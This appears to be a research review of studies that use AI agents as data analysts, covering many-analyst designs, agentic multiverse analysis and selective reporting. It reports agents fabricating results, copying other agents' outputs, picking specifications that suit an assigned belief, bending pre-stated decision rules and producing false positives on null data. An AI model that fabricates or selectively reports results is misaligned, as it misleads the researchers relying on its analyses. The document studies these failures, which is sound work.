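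They used four language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Qwen3. They gave each analyst one of five personas in its instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two pushed the analyst to find support for it.

In early trials, some AI analysts reported results they had made up, and others recalled the published red-card findings without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full record of every run. The auditor checked, for example, whether the analysis targeted the right estimand and whether the reported numbers matched the code's output. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). It rejected 48% of the runs by Qwen3 Coder and 18% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards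 runs by the same model.

The runs that passed still disagreed. In the voter survey, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of adjustment variables, the type of regression and whether to pool election years. The choice of model also affected how often analysts declared the hypothesis supported, greatly in the red-card and programming data and much less in the survey.

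The share of runs supporting the hypothesis also varied with the persona. It was higher with the persona that pushed hardest for support than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the survey and 66 in the programming trial. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Bertran and colleagues also gave AI analysts the written method of one human red-card team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's own. For that team's method, at least, the details missing from the written description hardly affected the estimate.

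### Choices that the reports leave out

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) looks more closely at 204 of these red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with the code of 19 human teams from the original study. Its tool uses language models to extract every decision from an analyst's code and match it to the written report. It then groups decisions that do the same thing into options, and mutually exclusive options into analytic choices.

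The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which the tool sorted into 777 options at 317 analytic choices. Most of those choices came up in only a few analyses. Only 17 were seriously contested and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. The choice of how to calculate the standard errors best predicted whether an AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported, but this is a correlation, because nobody assigned the choices at random. The count of 317 choices is approximate, since Balaji and colleagues got between about 281 and 317 when they repeated the final grouping step on identical input.

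A list written in advance would have missed many of these choices. Bertran and colleagues had coded the same runs with their own list of decisions, and 60% of the choices that came up most often in the analyses matched nothing on that list.

The written reports were also incomplete, though the AI analysts' reports were somewhat better than the human teams'. About 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code could be recovered from their reports, compared with 53% for the human teams. When a report described a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for the AI analysts and 85% for the human teams.

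Balaji and colleagues estimate that the reports never mention 7% to 9% of decisions. That figure roughly doubled when they used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to do the reading, and they have not established which estimate is closer to the truth.

### The same settings, ten times

Some of the spread appears even when the model and the instructions stay the same. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task a manager might give a junior analyst. Each model had to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments.

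They tested 48 combinations of model, prompting style and temperature, running each ten times. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but small differences in a server's arithmetic can still change the text.

Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, even at temperature zero. The differences arose mostly during data preparation. Scripts differed in how they sorted tied records, and this changed which appointment came first and which counted as a reappointment. Some scripts kept records with no named organisation and others dropped them. As a result, the estimates fell into distinct clusters.

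These differences rarely changed the conclusion. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. A few runs found one when the model wrote the whole analysis at once, but none did when it wrote the analysis in five separate steps. Cui and Alexander used only one dataset, and their models could not inspect intermediate results and correct their code, as an agent can.

### 150 agents and one fund

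Gao and Xiao adapted the design of Menkveld's finance project with human analysts for a pilot study, first published as *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026). They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6) about 7 billion rows of data, containing every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent chose its own measures and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market.

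The agents worked in isolated containers because, in trial runs without isolation, they had found and copied one another's output. The experiment, including two rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The table shows the first round, before the agents saw any feedback. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The last column gives the share of the variance between agents that the most influential choice explains by itself.

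| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | logarithm or original scale | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
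| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | logarithm or original scale | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | which measure | 62% |

Estimates for trading volume had the widest range, and the choice to measure it in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Agents that used dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a median fall of 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Like the human red-card teams, the agents had answered different questions, and both answers can be right because the fund's share price rose over the decade, so investors could trade fewer shares for more money.

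That explanation doesn't cover every case. Market efficiency here means how closely prices follow a random walk. One way to measure it is autocorrelation, or how well one price change predicts the next. Agents that used the absolute value of autocorrelation found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

A choice can also explain a large share of the variance when the estimates differ only trivially. For the quoted spread (the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell), the choice of scale explained 88% of the variance, but the middle half of the estimates lay within 0.43 points of one another.

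The model behind an agent strongly affected its choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio.

### Peer review and imitation

In the second round, two AI reviewers rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agents revised their work. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

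In the third round, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%.

Gao and Xiao call this imitation because the agents switched measures in both directions. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars changed to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares changed to dollars. If the top reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward that measure. The agents seem to have copied whichever report they found persuasive, without an analytical reason to prefer its measure. Gao and Xiao suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the views they are shown.

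The evidence of imitation is weaker for market efficiency. There, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure in the top reports, but they may have done so because they recognised a better method. Gao and Xiao tested only one round of review with simple instructions, and they accept that a better design might do more.

The human finance teams also revised their work in stages, and their estimates did converge. Some of that may have been imitation too.

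### A narrower range than human analysts

The human finance project lets researchers check whether AI analysts make the same choices as people. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the six hypotheses and the instructions that the 164 human teams had received. The data were 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. The model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers. They collected 158 AI estimates to compare with the human ones. Another language model then recorded which option each AI run had taken at every analytic choice.

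For market efficiency, seven analytic choices gave a grid of 1,440 specifications. The AI runs used a small corner of it.

| Option, for market efficiency | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend over time | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Leave outliers alone | 66% | 100% |
| Use daily figures | 32% | 1% |
| Use annual figures | 45% | 75% |

Weak human teams do not seem to explain the difference. Eight teams were in the top quarter for researcher quality, reproducibility and peer ratings, and their median estimates were close to the medians for all the human teams. The human study may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, but Huang and colleagues expect that to make the model's choices more like the human ones, which would shrink the difference.

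The narrower range of the AI estimates had the advantage of excluding the most extreme human estimates, which fell below −100,000% a year. Some human teams averaged daily relative changes and scaled the result up to a year, a method that Huang and colleagues consider biased. Menkveld (2026), in a blog post also titled *AI “Errors”*, calls this difference a benevolent error. He uses "error" for any difference from the human results and accepts that people are a debatable gold standard.

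How much narrower the AI range is depends on how one measures it. Huang and colleagues first placed every analysis on the shared grid and recalculated its estimate there. On that basis, the AI interquartile range was smaller for all six hypotheses, and it was zero for two of them. The estimates that the analysts originally reported give a less consistent picture:

| Hypothesis | Interquartile range, AI runs | Interquartile range, human teams |
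|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised spread | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 |

The range of AI estimates was narrower for three hypotheses, about the same for one and wider for two. The grid covers only the choices that the organisers listed, so AI runs that look identical on it may still differ in their code. The finding that AI analysts use fewer of the listed options is therefore better supported than the claim that their estimates always lie closer together.

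Gao and Xiao found the same preference with different models and data. All 150 of their agents fitted a trend over time, and none averaged relative changes. Their instructions asked for an average yearly change in percentage points, which may have encouraged that choice. But GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the human teams, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

Neither study settles how AI and human choices compare in other fields. The red-card data offer a little evidence, because adding the 19 human scripts barely changed the ForkSCOPE map of choices. But Balaji and colleagues consider that sample too small to show which choices people or AI analysts favour.

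### What agreement between copies is worth

Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models. On trading volume, 34 of the 35 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range was 1.7 points for the Codex agents and 10.7 for the Claude agents. A researcher who had run only the Codex agents might have concluded that the question had a settled answer. Similarly, a researcher who had run only Opus agents would not have seen the autocorrelation results for market efficiency.

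Averaging more runs of a model can't remove an error that all the runs share. Suppose a model's usual way of analysing the tutoring data puts its estimate off by 1 mark, and each run adds an independent error of typically 1 mark. A single run is then off by about √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 marks, and the average of 100 runs is off by √(1² + 1²/100), or about 1.0. But the 100 estimates differ only because of the independent errors, so their standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1 marks, about a tenth of the average's actual error.

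Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a finding is robust. Disagreement is more informative if the copies are answering the same question and their code is correct, because it shows that at least two defensible analyses give different results.

Gao and Xiao suggest that a mixed panel of models would cover more options than repeated runs of one model, and Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. But neither Claude agents nor GPT-5.2 used the method that most human teams had chosen for market efficiency. A mixed panel can therefore still leave out an option that is common in the field, and a researcher relying on the panel alone would have no sign that it was missing.

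## Can AI agents list and run every defensible specification?

One way to produce a multiverse with AI agents is to run many AI analysts on the same question, as Bertran and colleagues did. The other is to have one agent list the analytic choices and the options for each, then run every combination once.

### Sampling analyses or listing choices

Collecting analyses doesn't require a list, so it can turn up choices that nobody anticipated, but it finds uncommon options slowly. If 2% of runs take a particular option, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 runs will all miss it, and a 5% chance that 150 runs will. Popular options also get counted many times, as in the human many-analysts studies.

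Researchers can get more from each run by keeping the specifications that analysts try and discard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts assigned opposing or neutral views on immigration tested whether immigration affects support for welfare, and the researchers logged every specification the analysts fitted. Pooling the logs gave a specification curve without anyone having to list the specifications by hand. But analysts with opposing views explored different parts of the specification space, so the curve depends on which views the researchers assigned.

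In Gao and Xiao's pilot study, a single dataset took 450 agent runs, and additional agents mostly rediscovered the same choices. They decided to list the choices instead, and next built agentic multiverse analysis, a system that uses eight agent sessions per paper.

### Separate agents for listing, rating, running and checking

The system starts from a replication package, the data and code that authors deposit with a journal. One agent drafts a file that records the paper's main claim and the numbers to reproduce, and a person reviews the file. Another agent then tries to reproduce the published estimates, and the process continues only if it succeeds.

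1. **Listing.** An agent reads the data and code and lists every choice a competent researcher would face, with all the plausible options, including ones it suspects are wrong. Each option must name the variables or files it uses.
2. **Rating.** A different agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, using a written rubric based on the three criteria of Simonsohn and his co-authors. It judges the authors' own options by the same standard. It then picks the four to eight most consequential choices, combines their valid options into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications, and fixes the method for calculating p-values.
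3. **Running.** An agent writes and runs a script for the whole grid. If a specification can't be run, the script has to record the failure instead of substituting something similar.
4. **Reviewing.** Another agent compares the code with the rated list and recalculates three specifications chosen at random. If it finds an error that makes the estimates untrustworthy, the code goes back for repair, and the system releases no results until the error is resolved.

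Two more agents look up what the authors wrote about the most influential choices and assemble a report. A script must generate every number in the report.

The rating agent works before any alternative estimate exists, so it can't drop an option for giving an unwelcome result. But certain corrections nearly always raise p-values, so the agent can still guess the effect of some options, which makes the design closer to a preregistered grid than to a blind one.

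Across ten papers, the code reviews found 5 errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major problems. One agent labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomisation test. Another built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but let the real effect leak into it. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught them before any person did.

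However, the listing, rating and reviewing agents were all copies of Claude Opus 5, so they may share the same blind spots.

### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao tested the system on ten studies in information systems, finance and economics from a management journal. They drew five at random from a single year, picked the other five themselves, and kept all ten anonymous to protect the original authors. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten almost exactly, partly because Gao and Xiao chose only studies whose replication packages had enough material to do so.

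The agents listed 1,857 options, of which the rating agent judged 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final grids produced 1,755 estimates. A specification supported the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign as the published estimate and a p-value below 0.05. Papers D and F each have two sets of results.

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and p < 0.05 | Choice or check that most threatened the conclusion |
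|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | adjusting for variables measured after treatment |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | how to group observations for the standard error |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | how to group observations for the standard error |
| D | 96; 96 | 99%; 40% | 78%; 7% | a subsample selected after treatment |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | using already-treated units for comparison |
| F | 96; 74 | 100%; 68% | 67%; 20% | how to code the treatment |
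| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | a data-cleaning rule and the significance test |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | the significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | adjusting for trends that differ between groups |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | a placebo test |

Gao and Xiao write in their introduction that support for the conclusions ranges from unanimous to zero, but it was only ever unanimous for the sign. The highest share of specifications that also reached significance was 78%, for one of Paper D's two outcomes.

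The tutoring example can illustrate the grouping problem in Papers B and C. Suppose the district had drawn lots for whole schools instead of individual pupils. Pupils at the same school share teachers, so 50 pupils from one school provide less information than one pupil from each of 50 schools. If there are 50 pupils per school and schoolmates' marks have a correlation of 0.1, the correct standard error is √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4, times the one that treats pupils as independent. The standard error would rise from 1.4 marks to 3.4, and the estimate of 3 marks would be far from significant. In Paper C, the same kind of correction raised the p-value of the authors' own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the estimate hardly depended on the other choices.

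The rating agent judged the grouping in Paper C invalid, so the result reflects an apparent mistake as much as a disagreement between defensible analyses. The same is true of Paper E, which compared groups treated later with a comparison group that included some treated earlier. If the effect is still growing in the earlier groups, subtracting their change can make the effect on later groups look too small or give it the wrong sign. Gao and Xiao found that the published estimate came entirely from such comparisons. When they removed them, 84 of the 108 specifications had the opposite sign, though only one of those was significant.

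Paper J shows that a high share of supporting specifications can also mislead. Its conclusion held in 91 of the 192 specifications, but 90 of those also found an "effect" before the treatment happened.

The method also strengthened some findings. All 216 estimates for Paper A were positive, although the typical one was about half the published size. Significance depended on how the outcome was defined. With the paper's own definition, 58% of estimates were significant, compared with 2% with the alternative.

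The published papers discussed many of the decisive choices little or not at all. Five of the ten made an explicit robustness claim that their own data did not support. One paper reported that grouping observations by the unit of treatment did not change the results, but every main estimate lost significance when the agents grouped them that way.

The ten assessments cost $553 in total at list prices, with a median of $56 per paper and a range of $28 to $96. The median paper took 3.2 hours of agent time. These figures exclude the work of the people who reviewed the configuration files and final reports. Still, the *Nature* project paid most of its human analysts $100 for a single reanalysis.

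### 324 finance papers

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) extended the method to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that affect some firms or investors and not others. In one of these experiments, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling for every third stock in a large index.

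Gao and Xiao used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 18 roles. The median paper had 26 analytic choices with 215 options, from which the rating agent built a grid of 192 specifications. The grids contain 62,409 specifications in total. A typical paper needed about 88 agents, most of which only ran checking scripts. In a sample of ten runs, the median time was 22 hours and the median usage was 126 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), including text the model reread. Gao and Xiao do not report a dollar cost, so the $56 figure may not apply to this larger process.

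The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and rebuilt the data for almost all the others. This gave them many more opportunities to choose by result, and Gao and Xiao set several rules to prevent it:

- Agents that rebuilt or reviewed the data could not run a regression of any outcome on the treatment.
- The agent that reproduced the main estimate could not choose between readings of the paper according to which came closer to the published number.
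- An agent investigating a failed reproduction had to write down each suspected error before calculating its effect.
- The rating agent fixed the grid and the significance test before any agent estimated an alternative specification.
- No agent could read critiques or replications of the paper it was analysing.

Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting the claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10, a looser threshold than in the ten-paper test. If there were no effect, an average of about 5% of specifications would meet both conditions, because half of chance estimates have the wrong sign. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim, and the median was 15%. At least half the specifications supported the claim in 59 papers, and all of them did in 12. An average of 68%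 of specifications had the published sign, whether or not they were significant. Another 16 papers had reported no effect. In those, an average of 7% of estimates were significant in the published direction, close to the rate expected by chance.

Part of the apparent fragility probably comes from data that do not match the authors', so these figures do not show that three-quarters of the claims are false. The agents reproduced the main estimate for only 42% of the directional claims that had a published test to compare against. They succeeded for 15 of the 18 claims where they had found the authors' materials, but for only 39% of the rest. Where they failed, their sample size usually differed from the published one by more than 1%. On average, 41% of a claim's specifications supported it when the agents had reproduced its main estimate, compared with 14% when they had not.

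Among the reproduced claims, the original paper's specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, compared with 64% of specifications that changed one choice and 47% of those that changed three or more. A conventional robustness table changes one choice at a time, so it gives a more favourable picture than a full grid.

For 50 of the 306 directional claims, a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. For one paper about a state law, the claim held in 100%, 81% or 2% of specifications depending on which of three modern estimators the agents used, all of which avoid the comparison problem in Paper E.

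Errors remained after the checks. In the first round of code review, agents found critical errors in the grids of 49 papers, and all were repaired. But 108 serious findings in 69 papers were still unresolved at the end, and 14 of them could change estimates. In 115 papers, the rebuilt sample still differed from the authors' description in ways that the reviewing agent thought fixable. Forty grids fixed a choice at an option that the rating agent had called invalid, usually the one the authors had used. Gao and Xiao also had to discard two incomplete grids that the checking script had passed.

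### How much of the multiverse the agents run

The median finance paper would have 2²⁶ specifications, or about 67 million, if each of its 26 choices had two options, and most have more. The agents ran 192 by varying six choices and holding the other 20 or so at one option each, usually the authors' own. "Every specification" therefore means every specification in a small grid that an agent selected. If the rating agent wrongly judges a choice unimportant, readers can't tell from the results.

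*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a design with a similar limit. One agent pools the choices in a published paper with those in two reports by AI analysts, and keeps at most 20 before any alternative analysis runs. Another agent proposes one defensible alternative for each choice, or occasionally two. Pooling several sources should find more choices than one agent would, but 20 choices with two options each would still produce more than a million specifications.

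Researchers had a partial answer to this problem before AI agents could run the analyses. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, asked how much of a grid a researcher must run to rank the influential choices correctly. They compared three ways of drawing specifications:

- Uniform sampling gives every specification the same chance.
- Round-robin sampling goes through the options in turn and draws a specification that uses each one, so that rare options appear early.
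- Sketching favours the specifications that matter most for fitting a simple linear model of how the choices affect the estimate.

The better methods needed about 20% of the grid on average across five artificial grids and one real one. On the real grid of 2,977 specifications, round-robin sampling needed 9.7%, or about 290, compared with 16.2% for uniform sampling. Sampling can also mislead. On an artificial grid with several influential choices, one of which had a rare but powerful option, both of the more elaborate methods drew that option too often and overestimated the influence of the choice it belonged to. Liu and colleagues could detect this because they had run the full grid, but a researcher who stops early has only confidence intervals to go by.

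Sampling would also let agents vary more choices with the same amount of computing. If the 192 specifications were a random draw from the 67 million, instead of every combination of six choices, about 96 would use each option of each of the 26 choices. The difference between the average estimates for a choice's two options would then have a standard error of about σ√(2/96), or 0.14σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates. That is precise enough to detect a large average effect of any choice, including the 20 that Gao and Xiao held fixed. A random sample could easily miss an effect that appears only under a rare combination of options.

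No sampling method can recover an option missing from the list. For Paper I, every specification in the grid adjusted for trends that differed between the groups, and 10% of specifications supported the conclusion. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model never proposed that adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the conclusion.

### Who checked the validity ratings

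Nobody has compared the ratings in either study with human ratings. For the ten papers, people reviewed the configuration files before the runs and the final reports afterwards, but did not rate the options. In the finance study, a single AI agent rated each paper's options once, and the 324 agents rated 69,189 options in total. Bertran and colleagues consider it impractical for people to review such a large space, and note that nobody has settled how to evaluate AI auditors.

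The best available check is the repetition with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the two models gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options (66%). Random ratings in the overall proportions of the original run would have agreed on about 40%. The models agreed more about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and on whom (60%), choices that usually require more knowledge of the subject. The comparison leaves out options that only one model proposed, so it overstates how similar the two lists were.

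Gao and Xiao count six of the ten overall verdicts as agreeing. The shares of supporting specifications were often much further apart:

| Paper | Original run | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | different significance test |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | different significance test |
| H | 0% | 38% | different significance test |
| I | 10% | 46% | missing adjustment for trends |
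| J | 47% | 0% | different estimates, same verdict |

For Papers A, D and H, the models mostly disagreed about which significance test suits the design. When Gao and Xiao asked a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to rate the options for these papers, it accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's test for Paper H and approved none for the other two. All three models agreed on Paper B, where there is a textbook answer. The grids hold the test fixed, although it is an analytic choice like any other. Fixing it in advance prevents an agent from choosing it by result, but that one defensible decision can still change the headline figure from 78% to zero.

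The finance study has no such comparison between models. A paper's share of supporting specifications is similar when calculated from different halves of its grid, with a reliability of 0.93. Leaving out the questionable options lowers the mean share by only about one percentage point. But neither result shows whether a specialist in the field would accept the options rated valid.

Specialists could feasibly check the agents' ratings by rating a random sample of 200 options without seeing those ratings. This would estimate the rate of agreement to within about 7 percentage points. Gao and Xiao also propose testing the system on findings already known to be robust, on null results and on studies with planted weaknesses, because ten papers are too few to estimate how often it raises a false alarm.

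## Do AI agents pick the results they report, and can that be corrected?

Gao and Xiao's system fixed each grid in advance, so its agents could not choose a grid based on its results. Most people instead give an AI agent a dataset and a question, and it returns one result. The agent may have fitted dozens of specifications that its report leaves out. If it keeps whichever one looks best, it is reporting selectively, even if nobody asked it to.

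Selection is easier to study in agents than in people. Human analysts rarely record the specifications they discard, but an agent's logs can contain all of them. Researchers can also restart an agent on different data and see whether it chooses another analysis.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether a belief stated in an agent's instructions changes the result it reports. Besides the question about immigration and welfare, they asked whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They wrote two opposing beliefs for each question and gave each agent one. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, but not which answer to report.

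Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, with all its earlier results in view, and at the end it chose one of the 100 as its main finding. With 20 agents for each belief, there were 160 runs, each taking about 15 minutes and costing about $1.68.

For immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points. The difference among Borjas and Breznau's human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (calculated before rounding). Agents with opposing beliefs also gave different answers to the other three questions.

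Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with attitudes to welfare was due to chance. The gap shrank but was still 0.8 points, so opposing agents could reach opposite conclusions from data that supported neither.

### Exploring and choosing

In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round. Their averages then drifted apart as each agent decided what to try next, and the results they finally reported differed more than their tenth-round averages.

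Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 0.1 points in the first round, 1.0 in the tenth and 2.0 among the reported results. Exploration then accounts for 0.9 points and the final choice for another 1.0. In the real data, both contributed substantially for all four questions.

During exploration, the agents favoured options whose results tended to suit their beliefs. Specifications that measured immigration by the number of foreign-born residents mostly gave negative estimates, and those that used the rate of new arrivals gave more positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents. Across all the options, the more positive an option's typical result, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it relative to the anti-immigration agents (rank correlation 0.72).

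Two agents' notes show how this can happen without obvious misconduct. Both fitted simple regressions and found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. This concern was reasonable, but it also applied to the anti-immigration agent's estimates, and that agent didn't act on it.

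The design probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Each of the ten rounds began with an instruction to recall the assigned perspective. The agents also had to fit 100 specifications and pick one, which gave them a wide choice.

### Why reviewers did not notice

An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 judged 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%) free of major errors. People with PhD-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Pass rates did not differ detectably between opposing beliefs.

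The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), which may be no better than chance. If the AI reviewer also passed 86% of this sample, two reviewers passing analyses at random, one at that rate and the other at the human majority's 78%, would agree 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 70% of the time. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another as well.

The reviewers received only a summary of the specification the agent chose. They could judge whether it was defensible, but even better reviewers could not have told whether the agent had picked it over 99 others because of its result.

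### Agents told to find support

An agent may also select results because its instructions tell it to, as with Bertran and colleagues' most insistent personas. Miao and colleagues cite a similar finding by Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, that explicit prompting can push AI analysts to inflate their estimates.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated an agent's estimates from its verdict on whether the hypothesis is true. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They then repeated the runs with two other sets of instructions, one that gave the agent a belief that the hypothesis was true and one that told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

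| Instructions | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief in the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select results that fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In the original study, 8 of 72 teams of human analysts declared support for the hypothesis, close to the rates under neutral instructions. Claude Code's verdicts reversed under the last set of instructions, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the chance variation between runs. Checking only the regressions would therefore have missed the instructions' effect on the verdicts.

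Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example significant negative estimates for four of six outcomes. When told to select, it did so in only 8 of 20. At least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule declared support.

Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs declared support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 under neutral instructions. Some of these agents bent their rules. One introduced a new way of counting estimates after seeing them, and another chose a looser test when its main one gave a non-significant result. A written rule therefore keeps the verdict reliable only if someone checks that the agent followed it.

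### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Few researchers would tell an agent to favour a hypothesis, but many might ask for an interesting result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme in which the programme had no effect on anything. Each had 2,000 participants. They asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged them to discuss how exploratory it was. The four agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less at these rates:

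- GPT-6-Luna: 98%
- GPT-6.1-Sol: 88%
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 74%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 54%

The dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured twice. Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time. Three of the agents exceeded that rate, so they probably had more to choose from than outcomes. They could also restrict the sample or adjust for different variables.

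In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took the analyses GPT-6-Luna had chosen and ran them on new datasets that contained no effect. The results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should be for valid tests. The same analyses were misleading on the original data because the agent had chosen them using that data, not because the agents' code was faulty.

Simulated data might look odd to an agent, so they also used data from three published experiments. They shuffled the treatment in two and added an imaginary treatment to the third. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect of these fake treatments in 97% of 102 datasets.

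Another test used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants, which compared employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding and repeated the request on thousands of subsets of the restaurants. Its choice of employment measure seems to have depended partly on the results. It chose a given measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result than when another measure did. But it also had a default, full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers, which it chose 39% of the time even when another measure was more significant.

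### Agents that did not select

Agents don't selectively report results in every setting, and newer models seem harder to steer with beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result to the original, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

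The stated belief also had no detectable effect in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. But they averaged every estimate each agent produced, so their comparison would miss an agent that explored evenly and then reported only an estimate it favoured. The rise from 2 to 5 verdicts of support is also too small to interpret with 20 runs.

On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its analysis about equally often whether or not the result was favourable. On the full dataset, it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, because that would overstate the evidence. It named the original study in nearly a fifth of its reruns, so it might have been reproducing a known analysis, but disguising the dataset made almost no difference.

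An agent's good behaviour in one setting was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. GPT-6-Luna ignored the beliefs in its instructions but found a significant result in almost every dataset that contained no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 resisted selecting results on the restaurant data but reported false positives in 74% of simulated trials. Researchers therefore need to check an agent on the task at hand rather than rely on its reputation.

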